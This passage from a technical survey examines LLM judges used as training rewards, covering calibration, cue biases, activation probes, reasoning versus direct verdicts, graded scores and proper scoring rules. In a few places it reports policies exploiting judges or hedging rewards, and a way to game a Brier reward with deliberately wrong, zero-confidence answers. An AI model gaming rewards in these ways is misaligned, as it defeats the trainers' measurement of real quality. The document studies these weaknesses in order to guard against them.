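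A change in the share of correct answers could explain the errors in both directions. About 36% of the answers used to fit the Platt scaling were correct. If that share falls to 17% and nothing else changes, an answer that should have been scored 0.50 should now be scored about 0.27. On the full training set, where the policy was right much more often than 36%, the same scaling would make the reward too low, which is the error observed there. The paper proposes refitting on about a hundred labelled hard answers. A trainer might need to refit repeatedly, because the share of correct answers changes as the policy improves.

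The experiment is encouraging for rewards without written reasoning, but it doesn't show that they beat a reasoning judge, because the comparison judge wrote no reasoning either. The reward also measured correctness in mathematics, where every answer is right or wrong, rather than preference. On two benchmarks of preference pairs, a conventional preference model trained on 26 million comparisons was more accurate than the decision model, scoring 95.1% to 89.1% on RM-Bench and 89.4% to 85.2% on RewardBench 2. FuturixAI, which published the paper, also builds the decision model. The company trained each policy only once.

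The judge was about 15 times the size of its policy, which may also have helped. In Wang's experiments, small policies learned to exploit calibrated direct judges of up to a few billion parameters. Training for more than 100 steps might still have exposed weaknesses.

### Irrelevant cues that move the probability

In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested eight decision models, including Jev, as judges in October 2026. The models compared pairs of answers, and the researchers then added a cue that shouldn't matter, such as an invented citation, an emotional tone, or a claim that most people prefer one of the answers. They ran the same tests on seven conventional judges that wrote a short explanation before the verdict.

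On 439 pairs from public preference datasets, the decision models' calibration errors ranged from 0.07 to 0.25. The worst calibrated, Solar Decide, assigned its choices an average probability of 90% but was right on only 67% of the pairs. Readers can therefore infer little about a model's calibration from the label "decision model". The better-calibrated models were also no less biased.

In the citation, claimed-majority, tone and answer-order tests, 19% to 24% of prompts moved the typical decision model's probability by more than 0.10 without changing its verdict. Sending the same prompt twice moved the probability by only 0.003. A developer who checks only whether verdicts flip would miss these shifts, which happened about as often as flips did.

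In training, such a shift can reverse a ranking. Suppose two explanations of why the sky is blue beat a reference answer with probabilities of 0.70 and 0.62, and a cue in the weaker one adds 0.12. The weaker one now scores 0.74, so the update favours it, although neither verdict has changed. Repeated readings can't remove this bias because the cue works the same way each time. Lukassen and colleagues warn about using the probabilities as rewards in this way. They recorded only verdicts from the conventional judges, so those judges may have similar, undetected shifts in p̄.

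In most tests, 30% of verdicts with a probability below 0.6 flipped, but only 3% of those above 0.9 did. But giving the better answer an emotional tone or adding a citation to it flipped even confident verdicts. The emotional rewrite cut the typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%, though it may also have made the answer less clear.

The order of the answers affected all eight decision models but hardly affected the five conventional judges from 2026. Averaging over both orders removes this bias at twice the cost, which is still cheap, since the typical 2026 judge cost 37 times as much per comparison as the typical decision model. But decision models can be more prone to other biases that averaging doesn't remove. A claim that a majority favored one answer changed about 6% of Qwen3.8-27B's verdicts beyond chance, but 26% and 27% for two decision models fine-tuned from it. The experiment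 doesn't show whether the fine-tuning, the format or the missing explanation was responsible.

### What probes recover

A judge may give the wrong verdict even when its activations contain the information needed for the right one. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested this with 50 open-weight judges on LLMBar, a benchmark in which the answer that looks better is deliberately the worse one. The judges' verdicts, averaged over both answer orders, matched the human labels 45.6% of the time, while probes on their activations matched the labels 84.6% of the time.

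Much of that gain came from length. Always choosing the shorter answer scores 79.9% on this benchmark, and a probe can easily learn that rule. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore removed the influence of nine surface features, including length and position, before fitting the probe. It still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% when they shuffled the labels, so the activations contained information about quality that the verdicts didn't reflect.

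Probes helped much less on ordinary preference data. Across eight benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 62.5% for order-averaged verdicts to 72.1% for probes, but most of the gain came from benchmarks where length predicted the label. On votes from the Chatbot Arena website the gain was 1.5 points, and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data the probes did 2.7 points worse. On two tasks where the judge scored one answer at a time against a rubric, the probes gave no advantage.

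These probes apparently read the judge's activations before it wrote any reasoning, because the recommended procedure uses a single pass over the prompt. *Auditing the Judge* states that its probe reads the activations at the last position of the prompt, which contains a finished math solution but no reasoning by the judge. A probe at the end of the judge's reasoning would probably detect the conclusion stated there, just as the verdict token copies it.

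The probe in *Auditing the Judge* identified wrong solutions better than the judge's own probability did. When only 5% of the solutions could be reviewed, it caught 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points more of the errors across three models and two datasets. When the researchers tested each probe on the other dataset, with that dataset's generation settings, it ranked solutions less well in all six cases, and in five of them it did worse than the judge's own probability. This is a serious weakness for a reward, because training changes the answers the probe has to read.

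Probes can also supply labels for training. Mukherjee and Sitaram labelled LLMBar pairs in three ways and trained a small policy on each set with DPO. The policy's accuracy on held-out pairs was 46.3% when trained on the judge's verdicts, 78.7% on the probe's labels and 82.5% on human labels. On a benchmark where the verdicts were already good, the gain from using the probe's labels was one to three points. Both papers focus on accuracy and ranking, so anyone using a probe's output as a soft label would still have to check its calibration.

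### How much accuracy the missing reasoning costs

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, switched the reasoning of three small Qwen3 models on and off and had them judge the pairs in RewardBench in both orders. Each cell gives accuracy without reasoning, then with it:

| Judge | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 64.0% → 83.0% | 44.5% → 46.6% | 47.8% → 48.1% | 51.5% → 70.3% |
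| Qwen3-1.7B | 86.5% → 93.0% | 46.6% → 60.1% | 71.6% → 71.7% | 65.8% → 86.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 95.1% → 96.1% | 60.1% → 78.8% | 84.2% → 87.7% | 77.1% → 96.1% |

Reasoning raised the 4-billion-parameter judge's average accuracy by about 10.5 points. The largest gains were in the Reasoning category and in Chat Hard, which contains pairs with subtle differences. The gain on easy chat pairs was one point. In the Safety category, a detailed rubric without reasoning reached 95.3%, compared with 87.7% for reasoning without a rubric.

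The experiment sampled a written verdict from each judge instead of reading the verdict's probability. This handicaps a direct judge, which will sometimes write the verdict to which it assigns the lower probability. But combining several runs without reasoning improved the 4-billion-parameter judge by less than one point on average, so sampling explains little of the gap. These results agree with Wang, Zhang and Choi's finding that small judges rank pairs better with reasoning, but not with their finding that scores are often more accurate without it. This disagreement may come from the format, or from Qwen3's training to reason at length.

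The loss was smaller in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026), which tested judges that rate critiques of arguments in fields such as philosophy and AI safety strategy. Without reasoning, a judge's rating was the probability-weighted average of the digits 0 to 9. Claude Opus 4.8 didn't provide token probabilities, so the researchers averaged eight of its ratings with extended thinking switched off. They then compared each judge's rankings with a human expert's. For Qwen 3.6-27B, the ranking error was 0.1082 from one pass without reasoning and 0.0997 from three reasoning traces, so it was about 9% higher without reasoning. For Opus, the error was 0.0651 without reasoning and 0.0501 with it, a 30% difference.

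The Qwen judge then gained far more from fine-tuning than it had lost. For each critique, the researchers set a target distribution centred on the expert's rating, so the judge learned to give some probability to neighbouring digits. On one test split, the ranking error fell from 0.1106 to 0.0532 after twelve passes through 262 critiques. No human had to write example reasoning traces, which would have taken far more effort than ratings. But the researchers haven't yet trained a policy on this judge, and they expect reward hacking to be a major challenge.

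These differences between tasks fit the pattern in *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026). Judges with and without reasoning usually agreed on factual recall and short answers. Reasoning helped when the judge had to check intermediate steps in math or code, but it sometimes hurt by bringing in irrelevant considerations.

Zhuang and colleagues found that reasoning helped their 9-billion-parameter model much more on some questions than on others. On a varied set of held-out questions, reasoning raised accuracy from 79.4% to 80.3%. On DecisionPivot, a benchmark of decisions that require calculation or careful rule-following, using reasoning on uncertain questions raised the score from 22.3% to 59.9%. That score is the share of pairs of nearly identical cases in which the model answers both correctly.

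For the 27-billion-parameter model, the same change raised the DecisionPivot score from 48.0% to 86.9%. A version the developers had trained to answer directly reached 75.4% without reasoning, so training can recover much of the loss even on these tasks.

### Reasoning only when the first reading is uncertain

If reasoning helps on only some questions, a trainer can take a direct reading first and pay for a trace only when that reading is uncertain. In Zhuang and colleagues' system, the model returns its direct probabilities, p_direct, if the highest is at least 0.9. Otherwise it writes a trace, reads the probabilities again and mixes the two:

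p = 0.25 × p_direct + 0.75 × p_z

In one example, the model must decide whether a policy on data exports requires staff to approve, deny or escalate a request. The direct reading gave "approve" 0.408 and "escalate" 0.567. The model then wrote a short trace, found an exception to one of the rules, and gave "approve" 0.995. The mixture is 0.25 × 0.408 + 0.75 × 0.995 = 0.848, so "approve", the correct option, is still the most probable, but less so than with the trace alone.

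The developers chose the 75% weight because it gave a low squared error on held-out questions. On those questions, the models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters had calibration errors of 3.7, 2.2 and 1.6 percentage points. When the models always reasoned and used only p_z, the errors were 8.1, 3.7 and 2.8 points. But the best weight depends on the questions. On another benchmark, the 75% weight gave calibration errors 0.8 to 2.0 points higher than an equal mixture did.

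*ThinkJev* (2026) applies the same idea without training, sending uncertain direct readings to the same model's thinking mode. *Reason Only When Needed* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses agreement between answers instead of a probability. The model gives five short answers and skips reasoning if at least four agree. It skipped reasoning on 58% of a set of math problems. According to the paper's ablation table, this method cut the average time from 3.4 to 2.2 seconds and raised accuracy from 75.2% to 78.4%.

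Five answers are a rough test of a model's certainty. If a model would choose A 60% of the time, at least four of its five answers still agree in 42% of cases. In those cases the system returns the agreed answer, so the trainer gets a hard verdict on a question where the model was nearly undecided.

Routing also changes what a stated probability means. A 0.95 read directly and a 0.95 from a mixture come from different kinds of questions and may be right at different rates. Zhuang and colleagues found that routing lowered accuracy at the same stated confidence for 11 of 12 models. Picking the highest-rated answer has a similar effect because it favours answers that the model has overrated. Answers that their 9-billion-parameter model rated between 80% and 90% were correct 92% of the time, but only 78% when each was the highest-rated of 32 candidates.

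They therefore recommend calibrating the output of the whole system, using labelled examples that have gone through the same routing and selection. Across 184 settings, this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from as much as 20.5 points to at most 2.7. On unfamiliar datasets, the corrected probabilities were still up to 6.1 points too high.

The threshold also creates a problem for rewards. Suppose two answers get direct readings of 0.91 and 0.89 against the same reference. The first keeps its 0.91, but the second goes to reasoning, and if the trace ends near 1 or 0, its mixed reward is about 0.97 or 0.22. The gap between the two rewards is then much larger than the original 0.02, and which answer gets the higher reward depends on the trace. Using the same route for every answer in a GRPO group would avoid this.

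The threshold works only if the direct reading is low when the judge is likely to be wrong. A judge that is almost always certain, as GPT-4o was when ranking pairs without an explanation, would rarely reason. A low reading can also have two different causes. On the export question, the model hadn't yet worked through the rules, and it found the answer by reasoning. On the two explanations of why the sky is blue, a direct reading of 0.65 may already reflect how readers would split. With the 0.9 threshold, the judge would reason about that pair too, and the mixed probability would be about 0.91 or 0.16, depending on whether the reasoning focused on the child's age or on the physics. A trainer who used reasoning for math and code and direct readings for matters of taste would keep the 0.65.

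## Graded scores and calibration training for reasoning judges

A trainer can also keep the written reasoning but have the judge end with a graded score instead of a verdict. Even when the reasoning makes the judge nearly certain to write "7 out of 10" or "60% of readers would prefer A", the number still shows a degree of preference. Judges don't always use such scales well, so some developers train them to use the scales better.

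### Why a rating survives a near-certain token

Suppose a judge rates the short explanation of why the sky is blue, and its trace concludes that the answer is clear, leaves out most of the physics and deserves a 7. The judge is then nearly certain to write "7", which gives a reward of 0.7, while an explanation that gets a 6 earns 0.6. Because the score itself is graded, the trainer loses little when the judge puts nearly all its probability on one number. Taking the expected score instead, as Liu and colleagues did, adds little for the same reason.

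Ratings can also require fewer traces than pass/fail verdicts. Suppose two answers have average ratings of 6.5 and 6.0, and the ratings are normally distributed across traces with a standard deviation of 1. A trainer needs 32 traces per answer to estimate the difference with a standard error of half its size. If the judge only reports whether each rating clears a bar of 6.25, the trainer needs about 50 to estimate the difference in pass rates with the same relative precision. With the bar at 4, both answers nearly always pass, and the trainer needs about 415. Ratings therefore help most when the answers in a group all fall on the same side of the bar.

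However, a rating describes the answer's quality, not how sure the judge is. One reasoning trace might end in a 7 and the next in a 4, each with probability near 1.

### Ratings against true/false verdicts in training

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, from September 2026, compared the two formats in GRPO training. Two small policies wrote eight answers to each medical or scientific question. A judge checked every answer against a rubric, one criterion at a time, and gave either a true/false verdict or a rating from 0 to 10. The weighted average over the criteria was the reward. The stronger gpt-oss-120b then graded the trained policies on two medical and two scientific test sets. Each cell gives the score after training on true/false verdicts, then on ratings:

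| Judge and policy | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, training Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.140 → 0.139 | 0.266 → 0.255 | 0.371 → 0.400 | 0.302 → 0.333 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, training Qwen3-1.7B | 0.260 → 0.252 | 0.313 → 0.315 | 0.558 → 0.555 | 0.516 → 0.505 |
| gpt-oss-20b, training Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.158 → 0.164 | 0.280 → 0.285 | 0.383 → 0.402 | 0.334 → 0.349 |
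| gpt-oss-20b, training Qwen3-1.7B | 0.261 → 0.269 | 0.321 → 0.326 | 0.557 → 0.589 | 0.522 → 0.520 |

Ratings did better in 10 of the 16 comparisons. They did better in seven of the eight with gpt-oss-20b as the judge, by about 0.01 on average, but in only three of the eight with the weaker Qwen2.5-3B. Many of the differences are no larger than the variation between repeated runs. For instance, the 0.400 on ResearchQA has a standard deviation of 0.071. In a further test with Qwen2.5-7B as both judge and policy, ratings did better on three of the four test sets.

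The paper attributes the advantage to fewer ties. Ratings reduced the share of tied answer pairs in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject, and the share of groups with identical rewards in seven. But only 3% to 8% of groups had identical rewards with true/false scoring, because averaging over several criteria already made those rewards graded.

Another result in the paper suggests that ties matter less than this explanation implies. When gpt-oss-20b gave true/false verdicts without any explanation, the share of uniform groups for Qwen3-1.7B on medical questions rose from 6% to 39%. The policy's scores barely changed, at 0.262 and 0.323 on the two medical tests compared with 0.261 and 0.321. (The tie rates come from one run per setting.)

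Output order may also have affected the comparison, because the true/false prompt asks for the explanation first and the rating prompt lists the score first. The researchers also trained policies on true/false verdicts written before the explanation, which are a fairer baseline. Against that baseline, ratings still did better in seven of eight comparisons with gpt-oss-20b, again by about 0.01, but did worse in all eight with Qwen2.5-3B, by 0.015 on average. Ratings therefore seem to help with the stronger judge, while the smaller judge's gains probably came from giving the verdict first. The study provides less evidence about ratings that follow a written trace, although gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model and may have reasoned before writing either the score or the explanation.

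Although gpt-oss-20b's ratings trained better policies than its true/false verdicts, they were less accurate in all four settings when compared with reference labels from three stronger models. Repeated ratings agreed more closely than repeated verdicts in seven of eight settings, but the agreement measure gives 90% credit to two ratings one point apart and none to two opposite verdicts.

### Judges that use only part of the scale

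A ten-point scale helps only if the judge uses its range. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 graded Thai bar-exam essays on a scale with half-point steps. Its written justifications were coherent legal analyses, but all 15 of its scores on the essays used for cross-grading were either 3.5 or 7.5, so a trainer using them would in effect get a pass/fail verdict.

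The generous scoring described earlier also leaves much of the scale unused. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* tested judges on a scale from 1 to 5. Ties were so frequent that a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge rated the preferred answer strictly higher on only 50.1% of pairs, and InternLM2.5 20B did so on only 16.9%.

The grading scale also affects judges' scores. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that judges agreed most closely with human ratings on a 0–5 scale and least closely on the 0–10 scale that the training study used. *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) found that scores shifted most on narrow ranges and ranges with unusual starting points, and that the scores of larger and stronger judges shifted less.

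### Training a judge on the strength of preferences

Instead of relying on the prompt, a developer can reward the judge for getting the degree right. Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, describe such a judge, which the company Gnani.AI built for Indian languages and English. It starts from Gemma 4, a Google model with 26 billion parameters. After reasoning about two answers, it writes a helpfulness score for each and a ranking that shows which is better and by how much, with no option to declare a tie. These are the main terms of its GRPO reward:

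| Judge's output | Reward |
|---|---|
| Ranking favours the labelled winner | +4 |
| Ranking differs from the label by d | −1.2 · H₁.₅(d) |
| Helpfulness scores differ from the labels by d₁ and d₂ | −0.6 · [H₁(d₁) + H₁(d₂)] |
| Scores and ranking contradict each other | −0.5 |
| No readable verdict | −8 |

H is the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors and in proportion to large ones:

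H_δ(d) = d²/2 if |d| ≤ δ, and δ(|d| − δ/2) otherwise

The total for a readable verdict can't fall below −6, so any readable verdict beats an unreadable one.

NVIDIA's scales from the first section run from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and from 1 (the first answer is far superior) to 6 (the second answer is far superior) for rankings. Suppose the label for a pair is a ranking of 3, with helpfulness scores of 4 and 3. A judge that matches all three numbers gets 4 points. If it matches the helpfulness scores but ranks the pair 2, it gets 3.4. If it gives a ranking of 1 with helpfulness scores of 5 and 2, it gets 1.15. A 0/1 reward would treat these verdicts as equal because all three pick the same winner.

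This reward can also favour moderate verdicts on pairs whose labels are split. Suppose 60% of the labels on similar pairs are 2 and 40% are 5. Leaving the helpfulness scores aside, the average reward is 0.78 for a ranking of 2, 1.14 for a ranking of 3 and 0.01 for a ranking of 4. The judge therefore does best by slightly preferring the response that most labels favour.

Other penalties can remove that incentive. *FairJudge* (2026) gives each score a reward that falls linearly with its error. If 60% of the labels for an answer are 8 and 40% are 3, a score of 8 minimizes the average linear penalty, while a score of 6, the average label, minimizes the average squared penalty.

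In 78% of the groups in Gnani's training, every sampled verdict chose the same side. A reward for the right side alone would have given no signal there, but the error terms still distinguished the verdicts. This is also why Raj and colleagues subtracted the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. If three verdicts in a group earn 4 and the fourth earns 3.4 because its ranking is one step off, dividing would give the fourth an advantage of −1.73, the same as if it had chosen the wrong side and earned −1.2. Without the division, the two advantages are −0.45 and −3.9, so choosing the wrong side counts for much more than a small error in degree.

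A further adjustment rewarded the judge for using each ranking about as often as it appeared in the labels. The share of the judge's rankings that would have to change for the two distributions to match fell from about 33% to 8%, with no loss of accuracy. The adjustment therefore reduces bunching directly, but matching the overall distribution doesn't guarantee that the judge assigns its slight preferences to the right pairs.

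The judge scored 90.8% on RM-Bench, against 87.3% for a 235-billion-parameter reasoning judge. Raj and colleagues call its scores calibrated, by which they mean close to the labelled scores, but the labels for the Indian-language pairs came from Gemini Flash. They haven't checked the judge against the preferences of Indian-language speakers. They also don't report results for a version trained without the error terms, so it isn't clear how much those terms helped.

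### Comparing answers around a ring

To train a policy, Raj and colleagues had it write 16 answers to each prompt. Judging every pair would take 120 comparisons. They instead arranged the answers in a ring and compared each with the next, and the last with the first, which takes 16 comparisons. Each answer is shown first once and second once, so a constant advantage for the answer shown first cancels out.

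Judging each answer against only two others reduces the number of comparisons but makes the reward noisier. A mediocre answer compared with two poor ones may score higher than a good answer compared with two excellent ones. Graded rankings help here because a count of wins could only be 0, 1 or 2.

No group of judged answers had identical rewards. When the researchers added prompts that a program scored, 35% to 49% of the program-scored groups had identical rewards, and the training software discarded them. This changed the intended mix of 70% judged and 30% program-scored prompts to roughly 80% and 20%. A judged group can pass this filter just because its rewards are noisy, so passing doesn't show that the group contains useful information.

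Training on the judge's graded verdicts raised the policy's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, by 13.2 points, but the policy still lost behaviors that the reward didn't enforce. On tasks that ask for a short extract from a text, its score fell by 24 to 38 points because it wrapped the extract in a sentence. On tasks that called for English output, the share of answers in the right script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%.

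### Rewards for honest probabilities

A trainer who wants a probability can have the judge write one after its reasoning, such as "0.6", and reward it with a *proper scoring rule*. This is a reward that is highest on average when the stated probability matches the true frequency. The best-known example is the Brier score, which as a reward is

1 − (q − y)²

where q is the stated probability that A is better and y is 1 if the label favours A and 0 if it favours B. Suppose 60% of the labels favour A:

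| What the judge states | Average reward |
|---|---|
| 0.6 on every trace | 0.76 |
| 1 on every trace | 0.60 |
| 1 on 60% of traces and 0 on the rest | 0.52 |

The last two values are the same as under the 0/1 reward described earlier, but here an honest 0.6 does better.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, derive the general result. If a is the share of labels that favour A,

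average reward = 1 − a(1 − a) − (q̄ − a)² − Var(q)

where q̄ and Var(q) are the mean and variance of the stated probability over traces. The judge can't change the first two terms. To maximize the rest, it has to state a on every trace. The variance term penalizes disagreement between traces, which is where most of the uncertainty goes when ordinary verdicts concentrate.

They trained two small judges this way with GRPO, using 50,000 pairs with one label each. The labels came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which answered as one of several personas, such as a safety advocate or an everyday user. For testing, they collected ten labels per pair and measured the squared error between the judge's probability and the share of labels. Each cell gives that error, then the expected calibration error:

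| Source of the probability | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict probability | 0.116, 0.129 | 0.178, 0.210 |
| Verdict probability, temperature-scaled | 0.084, 0.083 | 0.117, 0.153 |
| Vote share over 30 traces | 0.122, 0.137 | 0.184, 0.208 |
| Stated after reasoning, untrained | 0.107, 0.087 | 0.157, 0.169 |
| Stated, trained with the Brier reward | 0.076, 0.088 | 0.089, 0.102 |

The trained judges had the lowest squared error and agreed with the majority label on 87% and 86% of pairs. But for Gemma, temperature scaling gave a slightly lower calibration error than training did, with far less compute. Voting over 30 traces did worse than either method, so these judges' vote shares poorly predicted how the labels split.

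Training also reduced position bias. Swapping the order of the answers changed the Qwen judge's stated probability by an average of 0.31 before training and 0.10 after. A logarithmic reward, which is also a proper scoring rule, worked less well than the Brier reward, perhaps because its severe penalties for confident errors made training less stable. Li and colleagues didn't use the judges to train a policy.

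### Training models to state their confidence

The same idea works for models that answer questions, where the model has to choose an answer as well as a confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence q. With c equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward was

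c − (q − c)²

With a Brier reward alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0. Adding the correctness term c prevents this. If an answer is correct with probability p and the model honestly states p as its confidence, the expected reward is p², so answers that are more likely to be correct always have a higher expected reward. Using a logarithmic score instead of the Brier score would bring the problem back. At p = 0.5, the combined reward would average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, less than the 0 for a deliberate error. A judge that states only the probability that A is better doesn't have this problem, because it gives no separate answer to get wrong on purpose.

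On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, training with the combined reward gave a calibration error of 0.03 and an accuracy of 62.1%, compared with 0.37 and 63.0% after ordinary 0/1 training. The model trained on 0/1 rewards also had a squared error of 0.37, and its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. It would have had the same results if it had reported 100% confidence in every answer.

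Damani and colleagues also tried measuring confidence by the probability of the answer tokens. This measure had a calibration error of 0.36, which they attribute to the model committing to an answer during its reasoning. Verdict concentration in judges follows the same pattern.

The reward reduced calibration error more than the written analysis of uncertainty did. The model trained on the combined reward had a calibration error of 0.09 without the analysis. Adding the analysis to the prompt of the model trained on the 0/1 reward only lowered its error from 0.37 to 0.34. Averaging the confidence over several analyses of the same answer brought modest gains, because the stated values already varied little.

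Several later papers build on this reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) also combines correctness with a Brier score, and *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) compares a Brier-only reward with one based on entropy. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) instead trains the model's distribution over answer options after it has written a rationale, which for a judge would mean training p_z.

### When the questions or the policy change

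Calibration learned on one kind of question carries over only partly to others. On six other datasets, Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA model had an average calibration error of 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the 0/1 model. The HotpotQA model also assigned high confidence to answers that couldn't both be right, and these confidences sometimes added up to more than 1.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a simpler reward for factual questions, which gives 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong answer. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than declining only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. Longer reasoning had led the model to give wrong answers when it should have declined, and training with this reward reduced that tendency. Of the test questions the model declined at low reasoning effort, it answered 41%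 wrongly at high effort before the training and 12% afterwards.

The developers first tried a five-level reward that also gave credit for hedging. The policy learned to exploit it because the judge inferred confidence from the wording of the answer. Having the answer state its confidence as a number avoids this weakness because a program can read the number directly.

A judge's calibration can also fail during training, as it did on the hard problems in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*. People's priorities can shift as the policy's answers improve. Every two weeks, Reflection AI collected new human ratings of its latest models' answers to 200–300 prompts. With early models, the annotators' overall preferences depended most on how fully an answer covered the question, but coverage mattered less and focus mattered more with later models. By the end, a judge calibrated on the first batch would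 probably have overrated long, thorough answers.
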